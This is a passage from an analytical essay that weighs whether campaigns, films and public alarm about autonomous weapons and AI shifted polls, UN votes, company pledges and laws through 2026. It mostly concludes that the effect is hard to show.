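About one in five respondents supported the weapons in 2018 and 2020, and in India supporters outnumbered opponents. Campaigners commissioned both polls, and the mention of moral implications may have nudged people towards opposition, though the definition of the weapons was fair.

*Slaughterbots* came out between the first two surveys, so it is tempting to give the film credit for the rise. The change in the list of countries can't easily explain it. If opinion in the original 23 had stayed at 56%, the three extra countries would have needed an average opposition of

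(26 × 61 − 23 × 56) / 3 ≈ 99%.

So opinion probably hardened, assuming Ipsos kept the original countries. But it is unclear whether the film contributed, because those two years also included the founders' letter and Google's dispute with its staff over Project Maven, and respondents weren't asked whether they had seen the film. The same calculation for the last two surveys gives 75%, which is high but possible, so opinion may not have changed at all after 2018.

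Campaigners value these figures partly because of the *Martens Clause*, a passage in the laws of war that dates from 1899. Under the clause, people remain protected by "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. Campaigners argue that if most people find a weapon abhorrent, it may already be unlawful.

Michael Horowitz tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons is in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). In two experiments, he described different circumstances to Americans and then asked for their views. People were significantly more willing to develop the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. Their answers follow the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. A poll about the weapons alone therefore measures what people would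 want in a world without rivals, which governments don't expect.

In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The link was stronger among heavy viewers whom the researchers had first reminded of such films. People choose what they watch, though, so some viewers may have disliked the idea of armed machines beforehand. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies, doubts in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that such stories help in any case. He calls science-fiction scenarios mainly "a vessel for fear" and says they don't show anyone a realistic change of policy.

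Recent polls are mostly about AI in general. In Pew Research figures that Salon quoted in June 2026, 16% of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Townhall, which opposes new rules, accepts that more than half of Americans favour a pause, though it names no pollster. None of these figures is evidence of opinion on autonomous weapons, because a person can want chatbots to be developed more slowly and still want a faster drone programme.

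### What the publicity changed

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012, a coalition of campaign groups formed in April 2013, and governments put the issue on the agenda of the UN's CCW that November. Early campaigners can claim some credit for putting it there. The researchers' letter came 20 months later, too late to have influenced the agenda decision, and the founders' 2017 letter came after governments had decided to set up the formal group of experts.

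Campaigners also counted the countries that supported a ban. The total was 19 at the end of 2016, 22 when *Slaughterbots* appeared and 28 a year later. Conferences, where diplomats meet campaigners and have to make a speech, seem to explain the timing better than the film does. Five countries had joined at a single conference in December 2016, before the film existed.

The General Assembly's disarmament committee offers a clearer test because it has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. Its resolutions received 164 votes in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. The texts differed, but the vote held the month after the greatest public alarm about AI to date drew no more support than the first. The most important change was that the United States voted in favour in 2023 but was voting against by 2025, which a new administration explains better than any letter.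 In November 2026 the Geneva conference again did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

Publicity seems to work better on companies, at least for a while. The staff protest that ended Google's work on Project Maven is one of the clearest examples of cause and effect here. In July 2018, Hassabis and thousands of others signed a pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. In 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots, saying that armed ones would damage public trust. But Hassabis later defended Google's decision to drop its own promise. According to Mounk's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Anthropic's contractual limit on autonomous weapons dates from June 2024, so the alarm of 2026 can't have caused it.

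Influence on laws is harder to trace. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Zooming In On AI* (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026), these risks include a model helping someone to make a weapon, if the result could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The wording closely follows campaigners' warnings, which suggests that they influenced it, but the similarity is the only evidence. The law applies to developers and sets no limits on armies.

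Two bills to ban superintelligence, one by Alex Sobel in Britain and one by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar in the United States, became public in the first days of September 2026. The sponsors must have been drafting them before Coxon resigned, so his post, which spread the same week, is unlikely to have prompted them.

Markey's request for a legal guarantee of human control over nuclear launches had a similar outcome. The Pentagon had already made such control its policy in 2022, before the article appeared. Congress endorsed it in 2024, as did Biden and Xi.

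The alarm more plausibly contributed to the White House accord of 29 September 2026. President Trump had dismissed guardrails for AI in the middle of the month, but two weeks later he sat with the heads of AI companies and promised "tremendous self-regulation". No other obvious cause fits those dates so well. The accord is voluntary, though, and one critic told the BBC that it lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes mandatory testing and a new regulator as still only ideas in early December. The strongest American action of the year had come in June, three months before the panic, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models for some weeks.

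Events may matter more than campaigns. According to the Los Angeles Times column, American regulation has almost always followed visible damage. A court stopped hydraulic mining in 1884, after the practice had wrecked much of the Sacramento Valley, and Congress created a stock-market regulator five years after the crash of 1929. Hermer writes that the risk gained public attention only after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, although experts had been warning of it for years. But damage isn't always enough to bring regulation. The strike on the school in Minab has so far led to no new limit on software that helps choose targets.
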